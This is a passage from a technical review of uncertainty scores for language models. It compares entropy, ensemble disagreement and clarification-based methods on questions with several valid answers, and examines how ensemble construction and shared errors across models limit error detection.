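average of KL(p_m ‖ p\*) = disagreement + KL(p̄ ‖ p\*),

so the members' average divergence from the truth is never less than their disagreement. (This divergence swaps the two distributions in the definition of shortfall.) High disagreement therefore always shows that the members' own predictions are off, even when their errors cancel in the mean. That matters if a system uses one member to answer and the others only to check it.

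These results are about guarantees, so they do not rule out a useful correlation on a particular set of questions. Entropy may still order a queue well if most of its questions have one answer. Even when answers vary, entropy can be linked to error if one knows how much variety to expect. Tomov and colleagues point out that if the truth were known to be uniform over the possible answers, the shortfall could be computed exactly from the prediction, and a confident prediction would be worse than an even one. With three equally common drugs, a prediction that gives one of them 98% and the others 1% each has a shortfall of 1.98 nats, while an even split has none.

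The impossibility result also applies only to scores computed from the prediction alone, so it does not rule out scores that use additional information from the wording of the question or from labelled examples of ambiguous questions.

### MAQA\* and AmbigQA\*

Tomov and colleagues needed questions with known answer distributions to test scores against the shortfall. They took questions from two collections, MAQA and AmbigQA, and had GPT-4.1 mini rewrite each one to ask for a single answer. For example, "What are the essential components of the fire triangle?" became "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?"

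The datasets MAQA\* and AmbigQA\*, which have 468 and 2,553 questions, include estimates of how common each correct answer is, based on counts of passages in English Wikipedia. A search found passages that contain both the answer and a keyword from the question, and a language model checked that each passage states the fact. The counts for the fire triangle were 31 for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen. For the name of one princess in *Frozen*, they were 188 for Elsa and 91 for Anna, which gives probabilities of 67% and 33%.

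Tomov and colleagues tested three models of 8 to 14 billion parameters, Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, each in a base version and a version trained to follow instructions. They estimated each answer distribution from 30 samples. To measure disagreement, they treated the three base models as one ensemble and the three instruction-trained models as another. The table gives concordance, the probability that a score ranks the question with the larger shortfall higher when two questions are compared. Random ranking would give 0.5. TriviaQA represents questions with one answer. The ranges cover the six model versions or, for disagreement, the two ensembles.

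| Score | TriviaQA | MAQA\* | AmbigQA\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Probability of the likeliest answer | 0.69–0.79 | 0.49–0.56 | 0.56–0.64 |
| Iterative prompting | 0.69–0.90 | 0.53–0.60 | 0.56–0.66 |
| Small network reading hidden states | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |
| Disagreement | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

Iterative prompting puts a possible answer into the prompt and measures how far the model's next answer shifts. It was designed for questions with several answers, but it did little better than the other methods. The impossibility proof does not cover the small network, which uses the model's internal activations instead of its prediction. The network was also weak on both datasets, so access to more information is not enough by itself.

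Disagreement scored among the best on TriviaQA but only at chance on MAQA\*. Tomov and colleagues found that the instruction-trained models usually repeated one answer even when several were correct, which may explain the drop for those models. If each model in an ensemble repeats a different correct answer, average member entropy is close to zero and all the variation among correct answers is counted as disagreement, much as in the example of the three certain members. The base models spread their answers more, but disagreement scored no better for them. Tomov and colleagues did not report total entropy for the same ensembles, so the test does not show whether subtracting average member entropy helped or hurt.

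Across four sizes of Gemma 3, from 1 to 27 billion parameters, the concordance of semantic entropy rose from 0.78 to 0.93 on TriviaQA and fell from 0.69 to 0.52 on MAQA\*. The smallest model often lacked any correct answer and produced widely varying outputs, so its entropy still indicated missing knowledge. The larger models came closer to the true distributions, so more of their entropy came from variation among correct answers. For the most ambiguous questions, many scores were worse than chance, as expected if the confident predictions are the bad ones.

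### Are passage counts the right truth?

The number of Wikipedia passages that state a fact is a doubtful measure of how probable an answer should be. Heat, fuel and oxygen are equally correct components of the fire triangle, however often each is mentioned. For the diabetes question, the best drug depends on the patient rather than on how many articles discuss it.

The choice matters because a shortfall against these counts is different from a wrong answer. Consider a model that answers "Elsa" with 99% probability and "Anna" with 1%. It is never wrong, but its shortfall is 0.88 nats. A second model gives 10% to a wrong name and divides the other 90% in the same ratio as the counts. It is wrong 10% of the time, but its shortfall is only 0.105 nats. A score that ranked the first model's answer as more uncertain than the second's would do well in this test but would be a poor way to choose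 which answers to review.

Tomov and colleagues defend the counts as an estimate of what a model would learn from unlimited training text. They cite earlier work that found that language models' answer probabilities correlate with such counts. Counts from two other text collections gave distributions similar to the Wikipedia ones, with average Jensen–Shannon divergences of 0.05 to 0.09. The counts are therefore stable across collections, but the distributions from all three could be poor targets. Tomov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that language models approach these distributions with unlimited data.

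Errors in the counts also pull concordance towards 0.5, so some of the collapse may come from the labels. When Tomov and colleagues allowed for the uncertainty in small counts, the concordance of Gemma 3's semantic entropy on MAQA\* fell further, from 0.55 to 0.50. AmbigQA\* has another complication. *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (2026) explains that in the original AmbigQA each answer belongs to a different interpretation of the question. Clarifying the question would remove that variety, but the theory concerns variety that remains even when the question is clear.

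In simulated tasks, the true probabilities can be known rather than estimated. In *ProbabilityBench*, Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) generate short memos from a known random process that hides some of the facts deciding the outcome. One memo describes a company whose true chance of defaulting on its debts is 12.3%. The shortfall of a model's reported probability can then be computed exactly. The study compares 16 models rather than uncertainty scores, and every task has only two outcomes. But running an ensemble on the memos would show how well total entropy and disagreement track the shortfall, without any doubt about the labels.

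### Counting only invalid answers as errors

A reviewer usually cares whether an answer is acceptable, not whether the model gives each acceptable answer the right probability. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) judges answers by that standard. Its dataset has 539 sets of three related questions. In each set, one question has a single answer, one asks for any one of several answers, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War," and one lacks a detail it needs, so the right response is to ask for clarification. People checked every question, and GPT-5 judged the models' answers.

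The table shows the average prediction rejection ratio (PRR) over five models for 5 of the 16 scores tested. The last column mixes single-answer questions with unclear ones.

| Score | One answer | Several valid answers | One answer, plus unclear questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 |
| Output probability | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 |
| Average token entropy | 0.593 | 0.405 | 0.445 |
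| Semantic density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 |
| Confidence stated by the model | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 |

Having several correct answers lowers every score here, but all stay above zero, the value for a random ordering. The results differ greatly from those on MAQA\*, and the definition of error probably explains much of the difference. A model that knows no valid answer tends to spread its guesses over many answers, so entropy still gives some information about whether the answer is acceptable.

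If a model divides its probability equally among four valid answers, each has a log-probability score of 1.39 nats, the same as a blind guess among four options, so correct answers look uncertain. Unclear questions had the opposite effect. The models almost never asked for clarification but picked one interpretation and answered it confidently, so responses that counted as wrong looked certain. Raising the threshold for review would reduce false alarms on questions with several valid answers but miss more of the unclear questions.

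All 16 scores come from a single model. The results therefore show how variety among valid answers affects entropy, but not whether ensemble disagreement would be a more reliable signal under the same definition of error.

### Adding an ambiguity signal

If entropy means different things on clear and ambiguous questions, a program that knows which kind it faces could interpret it better. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, train one small network to predict errors on ambiguous questions and another for unambiguous ones. A third network estimates the probability a that the question is ambiguous, and the combined error score is

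(1 − a) × score for unambiguous questions + a × score for ambiguous questions.

They also tried a simpler method, which trains one error predictor and adjusts its score in proportion to a.

In one example, a model gave varied answers about the number of levels in *Pac-Man*. The answer 21 is defensible as well as 256, because the difficulty stops rising after level 21. An error predictor using only semantic entropy estimated a 73.8% chance of error, and the simpler method lowered that estimate to almost zero.

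Their best AUROC on TriviaQA was 0.904. The next table gives PRR for Qwen3-14B with and without the ambiguity signal. The last column uses the dataset's label instead of the estimate of *a*.

| Dataset and scores used | No ambiguity signal | Predicted ambiguity | Labelled ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA, semantic entropy | 0.421 | 0.513 | 0.471 |
| AmbigQA, all six scores | 0.555 | 0.571 | 0.575 |
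| TriviaQA, semantic entropy | 0.641 | 0.759 | 0.673 |
| TriviaQA, iterative prompting | 0.204 | 0.568 | 0.196 |
| TriviaQA, all six scores | 0.787 | 0.795 | 0.788 |

The signal helps, but it is not clear that ambiguity is the reason. Predicted ambiguity often does better than the labels, although the predictions are poor, with an AUROC for detecting ambiguity of about 0.62 on TriviaQA and 0.69 to 0.73 on AmbigQA. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that a probability carries more information than a yes-or-no label. But in the iterative-prompting row, the label does not improve the score, while the prediction nearly triples its PRR, so the prediction probably carries other information about errors. When the error predictor already has all six scores, the label adds 0.020 on AmbigQA and only 0.001 on TriviaQA.

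Labels may be part of the problem on TriviaQA, where about 16% of questions are ambiguous and a language model did the labelling. Staliūnaitė and colleagues acknowledge that they chose settings on the same questions they used for the final results, so the reported scores are probably also too high. None of the six scores measures ensemble disagreement. Although one is called "mutual information", it uses iterative prompting with a single model.

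Mukherjee, Kloft and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models*, go further by attaching a separate output network for each kind of uncertainty to a frozen text encoder, rather than deriving both from one prediction. One network learns to predict the size of the model's errors, and the other learns to predict how much human annotators disagree. If three of five annotators label a passage positive and two call it unknown, the second network's target is the entropy of that split, 0.67 nats. Because neither output depends only on the model's prediction, the impossibility proof does not apply. Mukherjee and colleagues report that the correlation between the two outputs settles near zero, compared with more than 0.7 for standard methods. The method needs several human labels per example, which few translation or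 question-answering datasets provide.

### Disagreement across clarifications

Some questions have several answers only because they leave something out. "Who is the president of this country?" has one answer once the country and date are known. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, keep the model fixed and vary the question:

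1. A language model writes several clarifications of the question, such as "This country refers to the US."
2. The answering model responds several times to each clarified version.
3. A program groups the answers by meaning and averages the distributions across clarifications.
4. It computes the entropy of that average and subtracts the average entropy within each clarification.

The calculation is the same as for an ensemble, with clarifications in place of members, but disagreement now signals data uncertainty. It suggests the question is ambiguous, so the sensible response is to ask the user what they meant.

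Hou and colleagues tested whether disagreement across clarifications could identify ambiguous questions, using 200 questions from AmbigQA and answers from GPT-3.5. With clarifications written by GPT-4, the AUROC was 0.717, compared with 0.549 for semantic entropy. With the dataset's own clarifications it was 0.898, which means much of the remaining difficulty lies in guessing what a question leaves out. They also tested an ensemble made by varying the worked examples in the prompt. Its AUROC was about 0.55 using total entropy and 0.54 using average member entropy. All its members used the same model, so its poor performance is weak evidence about ensembles of separately trained models.

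Hou and colleagues used the total entropy across clarifications to detect wrong answers. Its AUROC was 0.723 on search-engine questions and 0.897 on arithmetic, compared with 0.697 and 0.883 for total entropy across the changed prompts. With 200 questions per test, gaps this small could be due to chance.

The entropy left after clarification is harder to interpret. Hou and colleagues treat it as knowledge uncertainty because they assume that unclear input is the only source of data uncertainty. The question about type 2 diabetes violates that assumption, because it can be clear and still have several correct answers. A generated clarification may also leave some of the ambiguity in place, as *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026) notes.

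Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition*, address the first problem by varying both the model and the clarification of the question. Total entropy then has three parts: disagreement between models, disagreement across clarifications within each model, and the entropy that remains once both are fixed.

| Answers from two models | Total entropy | Between models | Across clarifications | Remaining |
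|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both answer A to one reading and B to the other | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 | 0 |
| One always answers A, the other always B | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |
| Both split evenly between A and B on either reading | 0.693 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |

Total entropy cannot distinguish these cases. Ordinary ensemble disagreement separates the middle row from the others, but it is zero both for a question that needs clarifying and for one on which both models are simply uncertain.

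Vashurin and colleagues tested disagreement across clarifications and disagreement between models on 1,000 pairs of conversational questions, one intact and one with information removed. In three ensembles, disagreement across clarifications identified the damaged question with an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.79, while disagreement between models scored only 0.52 to 0.53. On AmbigQA, the ranges were 0.60 to 0.67 and 0.44 to 0.55, respectively. The method requires considerable computation because every model must answer every clarification. *Mind the Ambiguity* (2026) describes both clarification and ensemble methods as too slow for answering medical questions in real time.

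Vashurin and colleagues found that the remaining entropy was more informative about wrong answers on familiar inputs than either kind of disagreement. Ensemble disagreement subtracts that entropy, along with the effect of unclear wording. Including the remaining entropy is a drawback on questions like the one about type 2 diabetes, where it may come entirely from variation among correct answers.

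## How members are built and which errors they share

Disagreement reveals only errors on which the members differ, so the errors it can find depend on how the members were built.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues express this limit as a split of the members' log loss. They pool the members by averaging the logarithms of their probabilities and rescaling. For a question with one correct answer,

average member loss = spread + loss of the pooled prediction,

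where the spread is the average KL divergence from the pooled prediction to the members' predictions. It is a close relative of disagreement. Suppose there are two possible answers and both members give the correct one a probability of 0.1. Each has a loss of 2.30 nats, the spread is zero, and comparing the members reveals nothing. If one member gives the correct answer 0.9 instead, the average loss is 1.20 nats, of which 0.51 is spread.

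### Ways to build an ensemble

The methods differ mainly in how much training and storage they need. All of them require running a network about once per member for every input.

| Method | What differs between members | Training | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate training runs | Starting weights and data order | One full run per member | One network per member |
| Late branching | Data order after the split | One shared run, then one partial run per member | One network per member |
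| Dropout at prediction time | Which units are switched off | One run | One network |
| Low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA) | Small matrices added to shared weights | One full run, then a short one per member | One network plus small additions |
| Reduced-precision copies | How coarsely the weights are rounded | One run | One network plus smaller copies |
| Models from different developers | Data, design and training | None for the user | One network per member, or paid access |

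In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) set out the standard method for training ensemble members in separate runs. Each network trains on all the data, with its own random starting weights and its own random order of examples. They recommend five members by default. They found that training each network on a random resample of the data made results worse. A resample drawn with replacement contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, so each network has less to learn from.

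Late branching saves some of the training. Engineers train one network part of the way, copy it, and continue training each copy with the remaining data in a different order. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested this on small language models that predict text one byte at a time. If the copies split after a fraction f of the training, the share of the spread lost, compared with separate runs, is about

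0.857 × f^0.445.

The next table applies this formula to an ensemble of five.

| Split after | Training cost, in full runs | Spread lost |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of training | 4.6 | 31% |
| 50% | 3.0 | 63% |
| 90% | 1.4 | 82% |

The last row is an extrapolation, since the latest split tested came 62.5% of the way through training. Splitting halfway saves 40% of the training but loses well over half of the spread.

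Dropout needs only one trained network. Each run switches off a different random set of the network's units, which changes the prediction. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues note that these runs can be viewed as an ensemble whose members share parameters. In their tests, separately trained networks gave uncertainty estimates at least as good as those from dropout.

Large language models are expensive to train or store several times, so engineers often fine-tune small additions to a single model. *LoRA* stands for low-rank adaptation. As *Uncertainty-Aware Adaptation of Large Language Models for Protein-Protein Interaction Analysis* (2025) describes the method, each weight matrix W₀ of the original model stays fixed, and member m uses

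W_m = W₀ + B_m A_m,

where B_m and A_m are narrow matrices that the member learns. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and a rank of 8, each member adds 65,536 numbers to 16.8 million shared ones, or about 0.4%. *LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning* (2023) applies the method to models with 13 billion parameters. On commonsense questions, the ensembles were more accurate and better calibrated than a single fine-tuned copy. They also did better than ensembles made by dropout or by retraining only the last layer.

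Better accuracy and calibration do not show that the members disagree much. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues fine-tuned pairs of LoRA members from a checkpoint 62.5% of the way through training. These pairs had two to four times less spread than full copies branched from the same checkpoint. By the formula above, those full copies have about 30% of the spread of separate runs, so the LoRA pairs have roughly 8% to 15%.

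Training settings can change whether LoRA or fully fine-tuned members disagree more. In *ST-LoRA* (2026), which labels the pixels of agricultural images, LoRA members disagreed more than fully fine-tuned members for almost every class except the most common ones. The paper suggests that the fully fine-tuned members may have needed a higher learning rate to disagree as much. Anyone who uses a low-compute ensemble should therefore measure its disagreement rather than infer it from the method.

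### Copies at lower precision

People who run a language model on their own computer often use a quantised copy, whose weights are rounded to fewer bits to save memory. Making a second, coarser copy requires no training. *One Model, Two Precisions* tests whether comparing the two copies helps find errors. An 8-bit copy answers a multiple-choice question, and a 3- to 6-bit copy processes the same question. At 4 bits, for example, the program divides the weights into small groups and rounds each weight to one of 16 evenly spaced values between the group's smallest and largest weights.

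The study used two small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B, and 8,398 questions on science, general knowledge and commonsense. It chose the best lower-precision copy and score on half of the questions and tested them on the other half. The table gives the AUROC for detecting wrong answers. Cost is how much weight data the extra run reads, relative to one run of the 8-bit copy.

| Score | Extra cost | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-1.7B |
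|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the 8-bit copy | 0 | 0.682 | 0.767 |
| Best lower-precision score | 0.76 | 0.684 | 0.766 |
| Lower-precision scores plus confidence | 0.76 | 0.691 | 0.770 |
| Shifted answer options | 1.00 | 0.732 | 0.809 |
| Shifted-option scores plus confidence | 1.00 | 0.742 | 0.815 |

Scores from the lower-precision copy are no better than the entropy score, which takes no extra computation, on either model. Combining the two raises AUROC by 0.009 on the smaller model (interval 0.002 to 0.015) and by 0.003 on the larger one (−0.001 to 0.006). The best lower-precision score was one minus the probability that the 6-bit copy gives to the 8-bit copy's answer. Like Gorbett and Jana's surprise score, it includes both the second copy's uncertainty and its difference from the first. Jensen–Shannon disagreement between the copies did worse.

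When one copy is badly damaged, disagreement tends to be higher on correct answers than on wrong ones. The 3-bit copy of the smaller model answered 24.6% of questions correctly, about the same as guessing, and its disagreement with the 8-bit copy had an AUROC of 0.410. This can happen if, for example, the damaged copy gives 25% to each of four options on every question.

| 8-bit copy's prediction | Disagreement | Total entropy of the pair |
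|---|---|---|
| 97%, 1%, 1%, 1% | 0.320 | 1.097 |
| 40%, 20%, 20%, 20% | 0.013 | 1.372 |

Disagreement is highest for the confident prediction, which is more likely to be right. Total entropy is still highest for the unsure prediction in this example, because average member entropy outweighs the misleading disagreement. The study does not report total entropy for its pairs of copies. Mutual information among four 4-bit copies had an AUROC of 0.500, although running them took more than twice as much compute as running the 8-bit copy again.

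Random noise seems to work about as well as rounding. Noise of the same size as the 4-bit rounding errors gave an average AUROC of 0.597 over three draws (range 0.531 to 0.649), compared with 0.550 for the rounded copy. Across 14 rounded and noisy copies, the score became less useful as the copy changed more of the original answers.

Shifting the answer options worked much better. The program moves each option along by one place, runs the 8-bit copy again, and measures how much probability the original answer still gets. This raised AUROC over entropy by 0.049 on the smaller model (0.031 to 0.067) and by 0.042 on the larger one. A likely reason is that small models are biased towards some positions in a list. A rounded copy has the same bias as the original and tends to repeat the resulting error, while moving the options exposes it.

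Even the shifted-option score may not be worth the extra compute if a larger model is available. Using it to select 20% of questions for the 1.7B model gave an overall accuracy of 56.7%. Selecting by entropy needs no extra run, so with the same total compute, 51% of questions could go to the 1.7B model, and overall accuracy could reach 61.3%.

### Does disagreement collapse in large models?

Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, argues that disagreement can disappear as members become larger. The argument starts with members that are themselves ensembles, each averaging the predictions of a separate group of networks. As the groups grow, their averages approach the same distribution and the members stop disagreeing, although no network has learned anything new.

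Suppose an input has two possible tokens, and half of all trained networks give the first token a probability of 0.9 while the other half give it 0.1. The next table shows the results for an ensemble with many members.

| Each member is | Disagreement | Average member entropy | Total entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| An average of 16 networks | 0.02 | 0.67 | 0.69 |

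The disagreement among all the networks equals the disagreement between groups plus the average disagreement within groups. Treating each group as a single member moves the disagreement within groups into average member entropy. Total entropy does not change, so a reviewer who ranks by it gets the same ranking.

Kirsch split 24 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 into groups of different sizes. As the groups grew, they disagreed less on photographs of house numbers, which were unlike the training data, and their disagreement became gradually less useful for detecting those photographs. However, the number of groups also fell from 24 to 2, which lowers disagreement by itself. A small curve-fitting test avoids this problem by always using ten groups, and disagreement still fell as each group grew from 1 network to 64.

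Kirsch's more speculative claim is that one wide network behaves like an average of many smaller ones. If so, separately trained wide networks should disagree less than narrow ones, just as averages over large groups differ less than averages over small groups. In ensembles of ten networks trained on handwritten digits, disagreement fell as the networks became wider, while accuracy stayed about the same. Kirsch also extracted ten different sub-networks from a single wide network and recovered much of the missing disagreement. This supports the claim, but Kirsch acknowledges there may be other explanations.

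Disagreement can shrink on every input and still rank the inputs as well as before, or better. In the test on handwritten digits, disagreement became slightly better at separating pictures of clothing from digits as the networks widened.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared language models of different sizes from several public families and found that the spread among ensemble members shrinks gradually, roughly as model size to the power −0.12 to −0.20. A model ten times larger therefore has 24% to 37% less spread. The pooled prediction's excess loss over a perfect predictor shrinks faster, by about 42% to 53% for the same increase in size. Disagreement would then account for a growing share of the members' avoidable loss, although the size of that share depends on an uncertain estimate of the perfect predictor's loss.

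They also ranked pieces of text by how far a model's next-token prediction was from that of a larger reference model. For the larger public models, spread matched this ranking better than a single model's entropy did. This is good evidence that spread detects gaps in knowledge, but such a gap is not the same as a wrong output. The comparison also leaves out the ensemble's total entropy.

*Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) reports a stronger collapse in networks that make predictions about linked items, such as connected traffic sensors. Separately trained members had different weights but computed nearly the same function. They continued to agree when the inputs changed and their errors grew.

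Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that disagreement can be zero even when important knowledge is missing. For example, a single hidden coin flip might decide the answer to every type B question, while all the training examples are type A, whose answers are unrelated to the coin. More type A data would never reveal the type B answer, but one type B example would. If training leads every member to the best possible prediction, they all give 50% to each answer. Disagreement is then zero, but total entropy is 0.693 nats, which correctly indicates that the answer is a guess.

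Young also considers members that fit a single dataset exactly. In the simplified model, the variance between them comes from what the training data leave undetermined, because each member keeps its random starting values there. Doubling the scale of those values quadruples the variance, even though the data provide the same information. So disagreement can be too high as well as too low, depending on choices made in training.

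### A simulator on a slippery floor

When every member shares a blind spot, disagreement can fall while errors rise. Khan and Šiljak found this in their learned simulator of a pusher and a T-shaped block. They trained three members of the same design on resampled recordings. All three receive images through the same fixed encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers. Disagreement here is the spread of the members' predicted states, and there is no total entropy to compare it with.

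Under normal conditions, ensemble disagreement was a useful signal of error one step ahead. Its rank correlation with the error in the block's position was 0.56, and its AUROC for identifying the worst quarter of predictions at each step was 0.80. In imagined runs, the correlation fell from 0.56 at the first step to 0.22 by step 15.

These correlations compare predictions made at the same step. Pooling the steps makes disagreement look like a better signal of error than it is, because disagreement and error both grow as a run gets longer. Khan and Šiljak checked this by using the step number as a score. It ranked pooled predictions by physical error just as well as disagreement did, even though it contains no information about the scene. A planner already has the step number, so disagreement is useful only to the extent that it separates good predictions from bad ones at the same step.

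They then changed the simulated world partway through 200 runs and compared each run with an otherwise identical run without the change. The members predicted one step ahead from the last three real images, so their inputs could contain evidence of a lasting change. The last column of the table shows the gap between the predicted state and the state the encoder computes from the next real image.

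| Change | Physical error | Disagreement | Gap from the next image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | × 2.79 | × 0.77 | × 2.08 |
| More friction between pusher and block | × 1.45 | × 1.07 | × 1.30 |
| Sudden shove of 80 pixels | × 11.2 | × 1.00 | × 5.08 |

On the slippery floor, errors nearly tripled while disagreement fell by almost a quarter. An alarm set to trigger in 5% of normal runs triggered in only 2% of these. The shove row is less surprising because it measures disagreement at the moment of the shove, before any image could show it. But two steps later, with the displaced block in view, disagreement was still 0.74 times its normal level. The largest rise in disagreement, to 1.13 times normal, came from a change in lighting that did not affect how the block moved.

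Khan and Šiljak traced the failure to how the members use past images. A slippery floor looks the same as a normal one, so the only evidence that it is slippery is how the block moves from one image to the next. They removed that evidence by replacing the two earlier images with copies of the current one. On the slippery floor, where the block typically moved 46 pixels over the three images, this changed the members' errors by less than 3%. Replacing the earlier images with images from another run had a much larger effect. The members therefore use what past images contain but largely ignore how the block responded to being pushed.

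A separate classifier that received the same encoded images could distinguish the slippery floor from the normal one with an AUROC of 0.77, so the encoder was not the cause. A more likely cause is the training data, which had only one level of friction. On a normal floor the block moves only while the pusher touches it, so the current image and the planned action are nearly enough to predict the next state. Training therefore did not require the members to learn more from the block's motion.

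Adding more members of the same kind would not help, because different starting weights cannot create disagreement about information that no member uses. Predicting probabilities would not be enough either, since total entropy would still be based on the same incomplete information from the images. Khan and Šiljak suggest designing predictors that infer friction and similar properties from recent motion. The gap between the prediction and the next image responds to physical changes, but it can be measured only after the robot has acted.

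The study covers one task and three members, which were trained for only about 5% as many steps as the published simulator they are based on. Longer training might change the alarm rates, but it probably would not remove the blind spot, because the published simulator also ignored the block's motion.

### Do models from different developers share errors?

Models from different developers differ in more ways than copies of one design do, so they might make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they took the questions that both got wrong and measured how often the two gave the same wrong answer.

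| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same developer agreed on wrong answers more often than models from different developers, but only by 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on HuggingFace. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different developers and had different designs. Two Helm models with different developers and no publicly known connection gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

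Suppose two models are each wrong on 20% of questions and both are wrong on 12%. If they give the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, they agree on a wrong answer for 7.2% of all questions. Comparing their answers would therefore miss 36% of the first model's errors.

Models that get a question wrong can agree on the same wrong answer more often in specialised subjects. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but voting does not identify which one.

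Some of this agreement comes from the questions rather than from similarities between models. If one wrong option is especially plausible, even very different models will tend to choose it. Tieman and Markou (2026) adjust for this in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* by estimating how often other models agree on each question's wrong answers. The cause doesn't matter for error detection, because the shared wrong answer is equally hard to detect either way.

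Forecasting errors are also correlated across models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. Some correlation is unavoidable because an unexpected event makes most forecasters wrong in the same direction, but the models' errors were far more correlated than people's.

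Adding models cannot average away errors that they share. If M models have equally large errors and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their average error, relative to that of one model, is

ρ + (1 − ρ)/M.

With ρ at 0.77, averaging three models reduces the variance by 15%, and averaging more models can reduce it by at most 23%. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves a similar limit for combining the answers of correlated models. The chance of error levels off above zero as more models are added.

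Pairwise error correlations do not determine how often all members of an ensemble are wrong together. Suppose three models are each wrong on half of the questions, and the errors of any two are independent. If the errors of all three are jointly independent, all three models are wrong on 12.5% of questions. But suppose instead that four patterns are equally common: only the first model is wrong, only the second, only the third, or all three. The errors of any two models are still independent, but all three are wrong on 25% of questions.

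Real models fail together more often than their pairwise correlations suggest. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 developers on competition mathematics. All 67 were wrong on 5.2% of the problems, while a standard statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted 2.3%. The 5.2% represents only 17 problems, so its interval is wide, from 3.0% to 8.1%. In a smaller group of 15 models on mixed questions, errors had an average correlation of 0.53 within a developer's family and 0.46 across families, so switching developers lowered the correlation only a little.

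Chen's figure limits voting, because a vote cannot choose a correct answer that no model gave. It limits error detection less, because if 67 models give many different wrong answers to a mathematics problem, disagreement is high and the problem goes to a reviewer.

Choosing models for their diversity can reduce shared errors, though the known gains are modest. Tieman and Markou collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts. They estimated how much structure two models' answers share by measuring how much better the answers compress together than apart, after removing the part explained by length and character frequency. Pairs with less structure in common shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks. The average correlation between structural difference and shared errors was −0.22 after adjusting for ability and similarity of meaning. Groups of five models chosen for structural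 difference gave about 10% fewer wrong majority answers than equally capable random groups. Choosing models whose answers differed in meaning gave no such benefit once structural difference was held fixed.

Shared errors can also make disagreement look more reliable than it is. Kim and colleagues found that language models used as judges overrate less accurate models, because a judge accepts wrong answers that it would have given itself. If the ensemble members and the judge all give the same wrong answer, disagreement is low and the judge marks the answer as correct, so the test counts a missed error as a success.
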